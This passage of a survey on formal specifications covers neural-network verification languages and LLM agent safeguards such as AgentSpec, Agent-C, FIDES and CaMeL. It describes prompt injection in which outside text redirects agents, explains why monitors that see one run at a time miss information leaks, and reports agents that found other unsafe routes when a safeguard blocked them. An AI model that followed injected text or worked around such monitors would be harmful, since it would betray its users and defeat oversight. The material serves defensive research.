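Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. This enforces consistency between the grammar, the types and the semantics. Other researchers can use the Agda version as a fixed definition when proving verifiers correct, but it does not itself show that any existing verifier is correct.

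A verifier can follow the new standard without supporting all of it. Each conforming tool has a command that lists the features it supports, and a public VNN-LIB database collects these lists. A developer may choose to support only queries about one network, so a verifier may not accept a more-income query even if it is written correctly. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting the standard, and that the 2026 competition would include benchmarks written in it.

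### What a query can ask

Under the semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, every query has the form

∃*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ: *A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ

where *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ are the inputs of the declared networks. The assertions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ combine arithmetic comparisons with "and" and "or", and they contain no quantifiers of their own.

The more-income rule begins with two "for all" quantifiers. Its negation begins with two "there exists" quantifiers, and therefore has the required form:

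∃*x*, *x*′: *x* and *x*′ differ only in income, income(*x*′) > income(*x*), *f*(*x*) = approve and *f*(*x*′) = deny

The same method works for any *k*-safety requirement on a classifier if *k* is fixed and the conditions need only arithmetic, as is the case for global robustness and individual fairness.

It fails when a requirement mixes the two quantifiers. Suppose the bank wants every rejected applicant to have some way of getting a loan by earning more. Write *x* + *r* for application *x* with the income raised by *r*. The requirement and its negation are

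∀*x* ∃*r* > 0: *f*(*x*) = deny ⇒ *f*(*x* + *r*) = approve

∃*x* ∀*r* > 0: *f*(*x*) = deny and *f*(*x* + *r*) = deny

The negation still contains a "for all", which a query cannot express. The bank could instead list 20 specific raises and ask for an applicant whom the model rejects at the current income and after each raise. This needs 21 copies of the network and tests a stricter requirement, because an applicant might need a raise that is not on the list.

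VNN-LIB excludes such formulas even though an algorithm can decide them for networks built from ReLU neurons. Bollig proves this for every formula of a logic with unrestricted quantifiers, which can require, for example, that every possible output of a network come from some input. The proof replaces each network with an equivalent formula of linear arithmetic, whose truth an algorithm can decide using automata.

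A query also cannot express probabilities because, like a plain set of traces, it has no probability weights. It can be used to check whether a certain kind of applicant exists, but not how common that kind is.

### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two projects offer more readable languages and translate them for existing verifiers. CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, uses WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. In WhyML, `nn @@ x` stands for the output of network `nn` on input `x`. A slightly stricter form of the more-income rule, that a higher income never lowers the score, comes down to

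`(nn @@ richer)[0] .- (nn @@ poorer)[0] .>= 0.0`

for all pairs of applications that differ only in income. (The dots mark arithmetic on fractional numbers.)

CAISAR can pass this to tools that read only VNN-LIB 1.0 because it moves part of the formula into the network. It builds a product network from two copies of the model and a subtraction, so the user does not have to design one. CAISAR also accepts some other learned models, such as support vector machines, and can send one specification to nine verification tools.

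Translating properties into a form that verifiers accept can make them harder to verify. The ACAS Xu properties were originally in feet and feet per second, while the files that verifiers read contain rescaled numbers that a pilot could not interpret. The CAISAR team rewrote the ten properties in the original units and let the platform build the rescaling into the network. The verifier PyRAT had settled six of the ten rescaled properties within the time limit, usually about four minutes, but only two of the rewritten ones. Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to three rewritten properties that should have none.

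CAISAR's experiment closest to the more-income rule also compares two outputs. It checks whether two networks with five inputs always give outputs within 0.125 of each other, and every verifier ran out of time. In another specification, one network feeds a second. One verifier failed to prove that property, probably because it found a counterexample, and the other two ran for an hour without an answer. A bank may therefore be able to write its rule in CAISAR but not find out whether its model satisfies it.

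Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a language whose specifications can also guide training. The more-income rule could look like this, with incomes in euros and the helper functions `normalise` and `sameExceptIncome` defined elsewhere in the file:

```
@network
score : Input -> Output

approve : Input -> Bool
approve x = score (normalise x) ! 0 >= 0

@property
moreIncome : Bool
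moreIncome = forall x . forall y .
  sameExceptIncome x y and x ! income <= y ! income and approve x
    => approve y
```

Someone who understands lending but not machine learning could check most of the specification. Vehicle compiles it into queries for Marabou, a loss function for training, and Agda code for proofs about the software around the network. Without Vehicle, a developer would have to write the specification three times and trust that the versions mean the same thing. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the queries and the loss function agree with the original specification, but they have not proved this for the exported Agda code.

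Their example shows how a requirement on a network can support one on a whole system. A car drives along a road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and a small network decides how to steer. The car should never leave the road as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. In Agda, Daggitt and colleagues proved by induction that this holds for every controller *c* that satisfies

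|*c*(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25 whenever |*x*| ≤ 3.25 and |*y*| ≤ 3.25

where *x* is the current sensor reading and *y* the previous one. Vehicle then turned this condition into two Marabou queries, one for each way of exceeding the limit. The network expects readings rescaled by (*x* + 4)/8, so the limits −3.25 and 3.25 appear in the queries as 0.09375 and 0.90625. Marabou proved the condition for the trained network, which completed the proof for the car.

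Agda accepts Vehicle's report that Marabou succeeded and never examines the network itself. The report comes with a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if someone retrains the network. Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy example.

CAISAR and Vehicle can verify only what their underlying tools can. CAISAR does not directly support formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Vehicle rejects such formulas and shows where the problem is, which is useful when a specification is more than 300 lines long.

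### Turning a formula into a training loss

Differentiable logics translate a formula into a number that training can reduce, so that a network can learn from a requirement in addition to its examples. DL2 (2019), one of the first for machine learning, translates *a* ≤ *b* into max(*a* − *b*, 0), "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication, so a formula is true exactly when its number is zero.

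Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.4 with an income of 30,000 and −0.1 with an income of 40,000. The requirement that the first score not exceed the second has a DL2 loss of 0.5. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the first score or raising the second. The full training objective is the average, over all training examples, of

prediction loss + λ · (largest logical loss that a search finds near the example)

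where λ sets the weight of the requirement. The search stands in for "for all", so training covers only inputs near the examples, and only those that the search happens to reach.

Familiar laws of logic can fail when truth is represented by a number. In ordinary logic, "*A* and *A*" means the same as *A*, but in DL2 its loss is twice as large, so writing a requirement twice gives it more weight. Using the larger of the two losses for "and" would fix this, but if the losses were 5 and 4.9, training would receive no signal about the requirement with the smaller loss. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on numbers can simultaneously leave "*A* and *A*" equal to *A*, give the same result however three requirements are grouped, and always respond to an improvement in either part.

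Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up the first of these laws in a controlled way. In the form of their logic used for training, a negative number means true, a positive number means false, and "and" becomes

(1/*p*) · ln(exp(*pa*) + exp(*pb*))

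which approaches the larger of *a* and *b* as *p* grows. "*A* and *A*" now exceeds *A* by ln(2)/*p*, however large *A* is. This is a small error, but it can change a verdict. With *p* = 5 and *A* = −0.1, *A* is true, while "*A* and *A*" comes to about 0.04 and counts as false.

The negative half of the scale helps with training. In DL2, the loss is exactly zero wherever a requirement holds, so the search for violations has no direction to follow from those inputs. In quantitative linear logic, the number is higher when a requirement holds by a smaller margin, so the search can move towards inputs where the requirement might fail.

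Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with several logics. They attacked each model by searching for a violation near each test picture, and separately used Marabou to seek a proof, with a limit of 30 seconds. The table gives percentages of test pictures, averaged over five training runs.

| Requirement | Logic | No violation found by attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
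| Handwritten digit keeps its label | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Quantitative linear logic | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| True type of garment outscores all footwear, and vice versa | DL2 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | Quantitative linear logic | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces of a die is visible | DL2 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | Quantitative linear logic | 51.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

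Gödel logic is an older logic with truth values between 0 and 1. The digit classifier trained with it looked the best of the three under the attack, but Marabou could not prove the requirement for any picture and found violations for nearly all of them. Flinkow and colleagues point out that an attack's success depends on the loss function that guides it. A developer who trains and tests with the same poor logic can therefore be badly misled.

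Quantitative linear logic had the highest share of proofs on all three requirements, but the results varied a lot between runs. The 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points. All three networks are small, and Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative.

The theorem behind DL2 gives a guarantee only when the loss is exactly zero, which Capucci and colleagues note never happens in real training. They prove a result that covers every value of the loss by treating satisfaction as a matter of degree. They argue that two almost identical models should not get opposite verdicts merely because one is just inside a limit and the other just outside. This is reasonable for robustness, where the limit is usually arbitrary, but less convincing for the more-income rule, since an applicant who loses a loan because of a pay rise is no better off if the score missed the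 threshold by very little.

The theorem also covers only formulas without quantifiers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that adding quantifiers to such logics often makes their proof rules incomplete or their functions discontinuous. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says that existing differentiable logics differ so much that experiments alone cannot settle which is most suitable. Flinkow and colleagues give no bound that would let a developer infer from a low loss that the original yes-or-no requirement holds. The developer still needs a verifier after training with any of these logics.

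### NOMOS: testing *k*-safety

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2023), introduce NOMOS, which they describe as the first specification language for general *k*-safety properties of learned models. Their first example of such a property is the more-income rule. In NOMOS, with incomes in euros, it could look like this:

```
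input x1;
var v1 := getFeat(x1, 0);
var v2 := v1 + randInt(1, 10000);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 0, v2);
requires v2 <= 200000;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
# 0 = deny, 1 = approve
ensures d1 <= d2;
```

The first lines take an application and make a copy with a higher income. The "requires" line is the precondition, which here keeps the income realistic. The block in braces is ordinary Python code that runs the model, and the "ensures" line is the postcondition.

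NOMOS checks the rule by metamorphic testing, a technique for systems whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, loosening the conditions of a database search should not reduce the number of results.

NOMOS generates a Python program from the specification. The program repeatedly picks a random input, transforms it, discards it if it violates the precondition, runs the model and checks the postcondition. It records each distinct failure once. In the case studies, these programs were five to six times as long as the specifications.

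Because the transformation can be any function, NOMOS can express requirements that are hard to state as arithmetic on inputs. One is that if a classifier recognises a blurred picture of a digit, it must also recognise the sharp one. Another is that if a program lands a simulated spacecraft successfully, it should also succeed when the ground is lower and it has more time. Engine thrust in this game is partly random, so the specification compares ten games from each starting position, using the same random numbers for both, and requires at least as many successful landings from the easier position. Christakis and colleagues count this as a 20-safety property.

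They wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets (they use the word loosely, since two are simulated games). They tested each property 5,000 times and repeated this with ten random seeds. At least one model violated 26 of the 32:

| Dataset | Example of a property | Properties | Violated |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | More felonies never lower the predicted risk | 12 | 8 |
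| German credit | A worse credit history never makes credit more likely | 10 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | If the blurred picture is recognised, so is the sharp one | 1 | 1 |
| Spoken commands | If the noisy recording is recognised, so is the clean one | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel reviews | More negative comments never make a review look more positive | 4 | 4 |
| Lunar lander | Lower ground never turns a success into a failure | 2 | 2 |
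| Walking robot | Smoother ground never turns a success into a failure | 2 | 2 |

The 98%-accurate digit classifier failed about 16 of 5,000 tests, while the hotel-review model failed more than 750 for each of its four properties. Testing a decision tree took seconds, and testing a neural network on a fixed dataset took 5 to 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent running the network. Testing the walking robot took up to 13 hours.

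A property may go unviolated because it concerns features that hardly ever affect the model's answer. Christakis and colleagues found that four of the six unviolated properties concerned such features. They thought the training data had been sufficient to ensure the other two.

The detailed results give reason to doubt that the models satisfy all six. "More misdemeanours never lower the predicted risk" and "fewer misdemeanours never raise it" rule out the same pairs of predictions, but the tests of the COMPAS network found about 620 distinct failures of the first property and only four of the second. Each test starts from a person in the test set, then adds misdemeanours to check the first property or removes them to check the second. Adding them probably produces combinations that were rare in the training data, while removing them produces more common ones.

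Two of the six properties for which NOMOS found no violations restate, in the opposite direction, properties that the models did violate. One is that fewer felonies never raise the predicted risk, and the other is that the risk never rises when someone stops counting as a violent reoffender. As requirements on all possible inputs, these two must fail as well, which brings the total to 28 violated properties out of 32. A bank that uses NOMOS should therefore write each rule in both directions, even though the two versions are logically equivalent.

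Christakis and colleagues also tried using the failures to train a better lander. During training, they regularly tested the current version and then started some of the practice games from positions where it had violated a property. The share of such games grew as training went on. They compared ten runs of this guided training with ten ordinary runs, and picked out two versions from each run:

| Average over ten runs | Ordinary training | Guided training |
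|---|---:|---:|
| Failures of the version with the fewest failures | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Score of the version with the highest score | 206.7 | 229.1 |
| Failures of the version with the highest score | 22.7 | 18.4 |

Guided training reduced failures without lowering the score. The best version still had two failures, so the training did not make the model satisfy the specification. The study covers one game, and Christakis and colleagues present it only as a test of feasibility.

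*Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) extends NOMOS to models that translate programs between programming languages. Such a model can return several candidate translations, and which one comes first may be partly random. The extended tool therefore reports a failure only if every combination of candidates violates the property. With two runs and five candidates each, all 25 combinations must fail. This avoids false alarms but misses cases where the model's first choice is wrong and a lower-ranked one is acceptable.

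Christakis and colleagues suggest that verifiers could one day use NOMOS specifications too. This would be straightforward for the more-income rule, where the transformation only changes a number. For a specification that calls a game simulator or arbitrary Python code, a verifier would first need a mathematical description of that code.

### What each language can express

A bank could use the Python block in NOMOS to run the model on 1,000 applicants, count the approvals in each group and compare the rates, which the other languages do not allow. But NOMOS would treat the result for that sample as a pass or fail, with no allowance for chance. To check the similar-rates rule for a whole population, the bank would need a statistical tool such as VeriFair and would have to write the rule in a separate language.

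| Language | More-income rule | "For all … there exists" | Approval rates | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Only with a merged network | No | No | Proves or refutes |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Yes | No | No | Proves or refutes, if the verifier accepts several networks |
| CAISAR | Yes | Expressible, but not directly supported | No | Proves or refutes, through other verifiers |
| Vehicle | Yes | Can train for it, but not verify it | No | Proves or refutes, through Marabou; also trains |
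| DL2 | Yes, through Vehicle | Yes, through Vehicle | No | Trains, with no guarantee |
| Quantitative linear logic, as tested | No, only one input at a time | No | No | Trains, with no guarantee |
| NOMOS | Yes | No | Only for a sample | Tests |

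## Language models and agents: rules on actions and on information flow

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model with tools. When the model outputs a request such as "search the inbox" or "transfer 100 dollars", the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then generates its next step from the extended text.

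The record of an agent's run is a sequence of states, so the theory of traces applies to it more directly than to a classifier. Rules on an agent's actions are easier to write than rules on pictures, because a tool call has a name and arguments.

### Rules on tool calls

*Soteria* (2026) treats a run as a list of tool calls, each with its arguments and its result. One of its rules requires an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it:

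∀ call *c*₁ that cancels *x* ∃ call *c*₂ that looks up *x*: *c*₂ comes before *c*₁

The rule's "for all" and "there exists" both range over calls within one run, so it is an ordinary trace property. A "for all" followed by a "there exists" makes checking much harder in HyperLTL, where the quantifiers range over runs. The rule is also a safety property, because no later call can make up for a cancellation without a look-up. A monitor only has to store which reservations the agent has looked up so far.

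Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Their first example is about money transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent makes a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for permission. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider. The checks take milliseconds.

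The largest test used 750 risky requests to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent reached the point of running code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories where the code did not contain the requested fault. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. A person who reviewed the 333 flagged programs let 58 run because they were harmless. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

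These results show that the language can express the risks in the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about new risks, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for code instead, with a tenth of the cases as examples, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts from expert-written rules and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

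AgentSpec's rules are also only as exact as the code that checks their conditions. For example, somebody has to write the code that decides who counts as a family member, and AgentSpec uses the result without verifying it.

Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run, translates the record and the rules into logic, and has a solver determine whether the rules still hold. If they do not, the model has to write a different call. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, models with downloadable weights complied with the rules at these average rates:

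| Safeguard | Compliance |
|---|---:|
| None | 37.8% |
| DynaGuard, a second language model that judges the first | 73.8% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% |
| Agent-C | 100% |

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed more tasks within the rules, 75.2% instead of 71.8%.

That is unusual. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. Agent-C may do better because it steers the model to a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. But the review gives most of the main findings in this field its lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies.

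An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of the form "never do this before that", so a specification also needs liveness requirements. These are easier to check for agents than for systems that run forever. *AgentLTL* (2026) builds on a version of temporal logic for finite traces, in which "eventually" means "before the run ends", so a checker can detect a violation from a finished log.

### What the record has to contain

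A monitor can only check what somebody recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can look backwards. One of them is

□∀*a*: destructive(*a*) ⇒ ◆approved(*a*)

where ◆ means "now or at some earlier time". They ran an existing monitor over thousands of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Some of these runs contain outside text that tries to redirect the agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which it succeeded, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. In banking they flagged 97.4% and 79.2%.

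AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so every destructive action violated the rule, and a simple list of risky verbs would have given the same verdicts. The problem was the missing data rather than the logic. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future recordings should include.

### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Rules on tool calls restrict what an agent does, whatever the reason. Sometimes the reason matters too. Suppose that an assistant can read a user's inbox and send files, and that the user does not want text from unknown senders to affect who receives a file. Compare two runs:

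| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Send the budget to someone in finance | The same |
| Address book | Ana and Ben work in finance | The same |
| Stranger's email | Asks about opening hours | Mentions that Ben is in the office today |
| File goes to | Ana | Ben |

Ana and Ben both work in finance, so a rule that the recipient must work there accepts both runs. The pair still violates the user's requirement, because only the stranger's email can explain the difference (assume for now that the model is deterministic). The requirement is noninterference, with untrusted text in the role of the secret:

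∀*t*, *t*′ ∈ *T*: trusted(*t*) = trusted(*t*′) ⇒ recipient(*t*) = recipient(*t*′)

Here trusted(*t*) consists of the request and the address book. The requirement is a 2-safety property. It is strict because the assistant may not use what the stranger said about Ben even if it is correct.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that enforces such policies with labels. The labels mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list the people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

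Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with the policy. A simple agent soon gets stuck under this regime, because one untrusted email makes everything that the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. If the user asks for a summary of three emails to go to Ana, the steps are:

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
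2. A separate model without tools reads the text and writes the summary into another variable.
3. The planning model sends that variable to Ana.

The recipient depends only on the user's request. This policy still allows the stranger's text to distort the summary. If the plan depends on an email's content, such as whether the sender proposes a meeting, the separate model can return only a yes or no. A policy may let the planning model see that answer, since a single bit gives an outsider little influence.

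In the AgentDojo tests, outside text redirected a basic agent without a policy 152 times, but never redirected any of the agents with the policy. The table shows how much the policy hindered ordinary work, measured by the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when no outsider interfered.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, policy | FIDES, policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
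| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completes more tasks than the basic agent under the same policy, except in travel, but far fewer than an agent with no policy. Part of this loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's result for travel from 41% to 68%.

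For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It prevents the agent from copying secret data into a public place, but the agent's choice of actions can still reveal something secret. If the agent books a taxi only when a confidential diary contains a hospital appointment, anyone who sees the booking learns about the appointment. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action once it had read a secret.

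### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also separates a planning model from a reading model. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads anything untrusted. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Policies are Python functions that allow or deny each tool call.

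Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without outside interference, and it completed 49. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

CaMeL's plan exists before the agent acts, so a model checker can examine it first. CaMeLoT does this with temporal logic, and can therefore enforce liveness requirements such as "the agent resolves or escalates every incident ticket it opens". A runtime monitor would notice the missing step only at the end of the run. In a test on computer security work, CaMeLoT rejected all seven faulty plans, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The test favoured CaMeLoT, since its developers chose rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express. CaMeLoT also covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other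 six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL has a proof of noninterference for arbitrary agents. Garby and colleagues point to a classic difficulty. If a program changes a variable only when a secret is true, leaving the variable unchanged also reveals the secret. A system that attaches labels as it executes each assignment attaches no label when the assignment does not happen.

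Their own language, LLMbda, can describe agents of many designs, including ones that write and run code. They proved probabilistic noninterference for every program in it and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from a run that never finishes. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and outside text redirected it in two of 1,296 runs. The guarantee against untrusted influence is weaker wherever a program explicitly declares an untrusted value trusted, but an auditor can find these places in the code.

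People can carry information past any of these systems. *PerMIT* (2026), which gives machine-checked guarantees for an agent's long-term memory, notes that text on the screen can influence what the user types next, which the system treats as trusted.

### Why the monitor needs old runs

The two runs of the email assistant differ only in the stranger's email and the recipient. Each run is acceptable by itself, so a monitor can detect the violation only by comparing them. If the first run happens on Monday and the second on Thursday, the monitor must keep a record of Monday's run until Thursday.

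Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, turn this into a theorem about agents. Their example is an assistant that may disclose when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. They require that

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

for every two runs *t* and *t*′. Here low is the request, hi is the private calendar, *D* keeps only the free and busy times, obs is what the assistant discloses, and α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy.

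A system with only one run satisfies the requirement, because that run agrees with itself. Any single run could therefore come from a compliant system. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept every run, so it never detects a violation, however intelligent it is.

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge a pair of runs in which the assistant offered a different time slot depending on why the user was busy. When each model judged 30 versions step by step, eight never objected and the ninth objected to three, about as often as it objected to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight found the problem all 30 times and one found it 17 times. None of the six existing safeguards in the study, including FIDES and CaMeL, compares runs.

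Violations of this sort happen in ordinary software. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a conference website that listed an author's papers. An accepted paper had the note "not yet assigned" in the session column, and a rejected paper had a blank. Of two papers without an official decision, one had the note and the other had a blank, so the author could infer both results by comparing rows, although no single row revealed a result.

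They store past runs as a tree, which stores a shared beginning only once. This would suit agents, whose runs often start with the same instructions. But two users rarely make the same request with the same address book, so often no stored run will match the current one. The monitor then has to create one by running the agent again with different untrusted text. Alternatively, the developers can prevent the violation by composing the answer only from permitted information, much as FIDES does when it chooses a recipient.

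Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 by comparing runs and found no leak in 80 episodes, which puts the true leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak because the comparison program counted a word whose use happened to vary, even though the time slots on offer were identical. The choice of α can therefore determine whether a test reports a leak.

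### Sampling and the likeliest output

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ by chance. Requiring identical outputs would forbid this harmless randomness. The natural replacement is probabilistic noninterference, which compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. One pair of runs can't prove a violation of this property, so the tester needs many runs for each secret and gets a statistical answer.

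Developers can also set a model to give its likeliest output every time. This seems the more cautious setting, but it removes traces, and Clarkson and Schneider showed that such a refinement can destroy secrecy. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with these probabilities:

| Secret | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 49% | 51% |

With sampling, both answers are possible whatever the secret is, so the model satisfies generalized noninterference. If both secrets are equally likely, an observer who guesses the secret from one answer is right 51% of the time. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it says "yes" for 0 and "no" for 1, and the observer is right every time. A tester who samples the model and finds that the secret shifts the probabilities by only two points is correct, but that result does not apply when the model always gives the likelier answer.

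One might hope that exact equality would carry over. It does if the observer sees everything that the model writes and ties always go the same way. But many models write private notes before they answer. Suppose the model first writes note *a* with probability 0.6 or note *b* with probability 0.4, and then answers:

| Secret | "Yes" after *a* | "Yes" after *b* | "Yes" overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
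| 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1/4 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.6 · 1/3 + 0.4 · 3/4 = 0.5 |

A sampled answer reveals nothing about the secret. But if the model picks the most likely option at each step, it always outputs *a*, followed by the answer "yes" for secret 0 and "no" for secret 1.

This problem does not affect rules on single runs, because refinement preserves trace properties. The opposite inference, from the most likely output to sampled outputs, fails even for these rules, because sampling can produce outputs that a test of only the most likely ones would miss.

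### Consistency checks

Nobody can write down the right answer to every question that people ask a language model, but some sets of answers cannot all be right. Testers can use this in the same way as metamorphic testing. If two questions mean the same, the model should give the same answer to both, which is semantic invariance and therefore 2-safety. For a model that estimates probabilities, the rules of probability give further tests:

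| Requirement | Answers needed to refute it |
|---|---:|
| P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 2 |
| P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*) | 2 |
| P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) | 4 |

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 60% chance that it will not. The two answers should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so a tester knows before the election that at least one of them is off by ten points or more.

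*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such tests to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible for a record. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the testers added a felony to the defendant's history. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make by betting against its forecasts. More consistent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts.

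Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes all three tests in the table. A sampled model may also contradict itself by chance, so a single failed pair shows little about its usual behaviour. The tester can instead set a limit on how often the model contradicts itself, which turns the requirement into a statistical property. *Lumos* (2025) offers a specification language for requirements on language models, including relational ones, such as the requirement that an answer should not change with the group a person belongs to.

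*Humanity's First Exam* showed that newer models are still inconsistent when questions are repeated or slightly altered. The test used correct answers, but a tester could compare a model's responses to the variants without them.

### Behaviour written in prose

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long documents that set out in ordinary English how each company's models should behave. They cover matters that nobody has formalised, such as how frank a model should be with someone in distress. They are not formal specifications by Wing's definition, because no exact rule determines which behaviour satisfies them.

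In terms of traces, such a document has a gap if it permits very different answers to a request where its writers would have wanted only one, and a contradiction if it permits no answer. A solver can look for contradictions in a set of formulas, but researchers have to use examples to look for them in prose.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated situations in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement was a good predictor of problems in the model specs, including principles that contradict each other and passages with several plausible readings. Disagreement between models from different companies may only reflect the companies'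 different intentions, so someone still has to read the relevant passage to check whether it has a problem.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This figure depends on how the judges interpret the guidelines, whereas two correct verifiers cannot give conflicting answers about whether a model satisfies a formula.

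Translating prose into logic moves the difficulty to the translation. In the shop's written policy for customer service, a refund may go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this as

same payment method, or the name of the payment method contains "gift_card"

and call the result faithful. But the formula does not require the gift card to exist or to belong to the customer, although the refund tool may check this itself. The policy also lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, while the formula that they print accepts only email. Agent-C's 100% compliance is a result about formulas like these, and a reader of the policy might judge some of the same runs differently.

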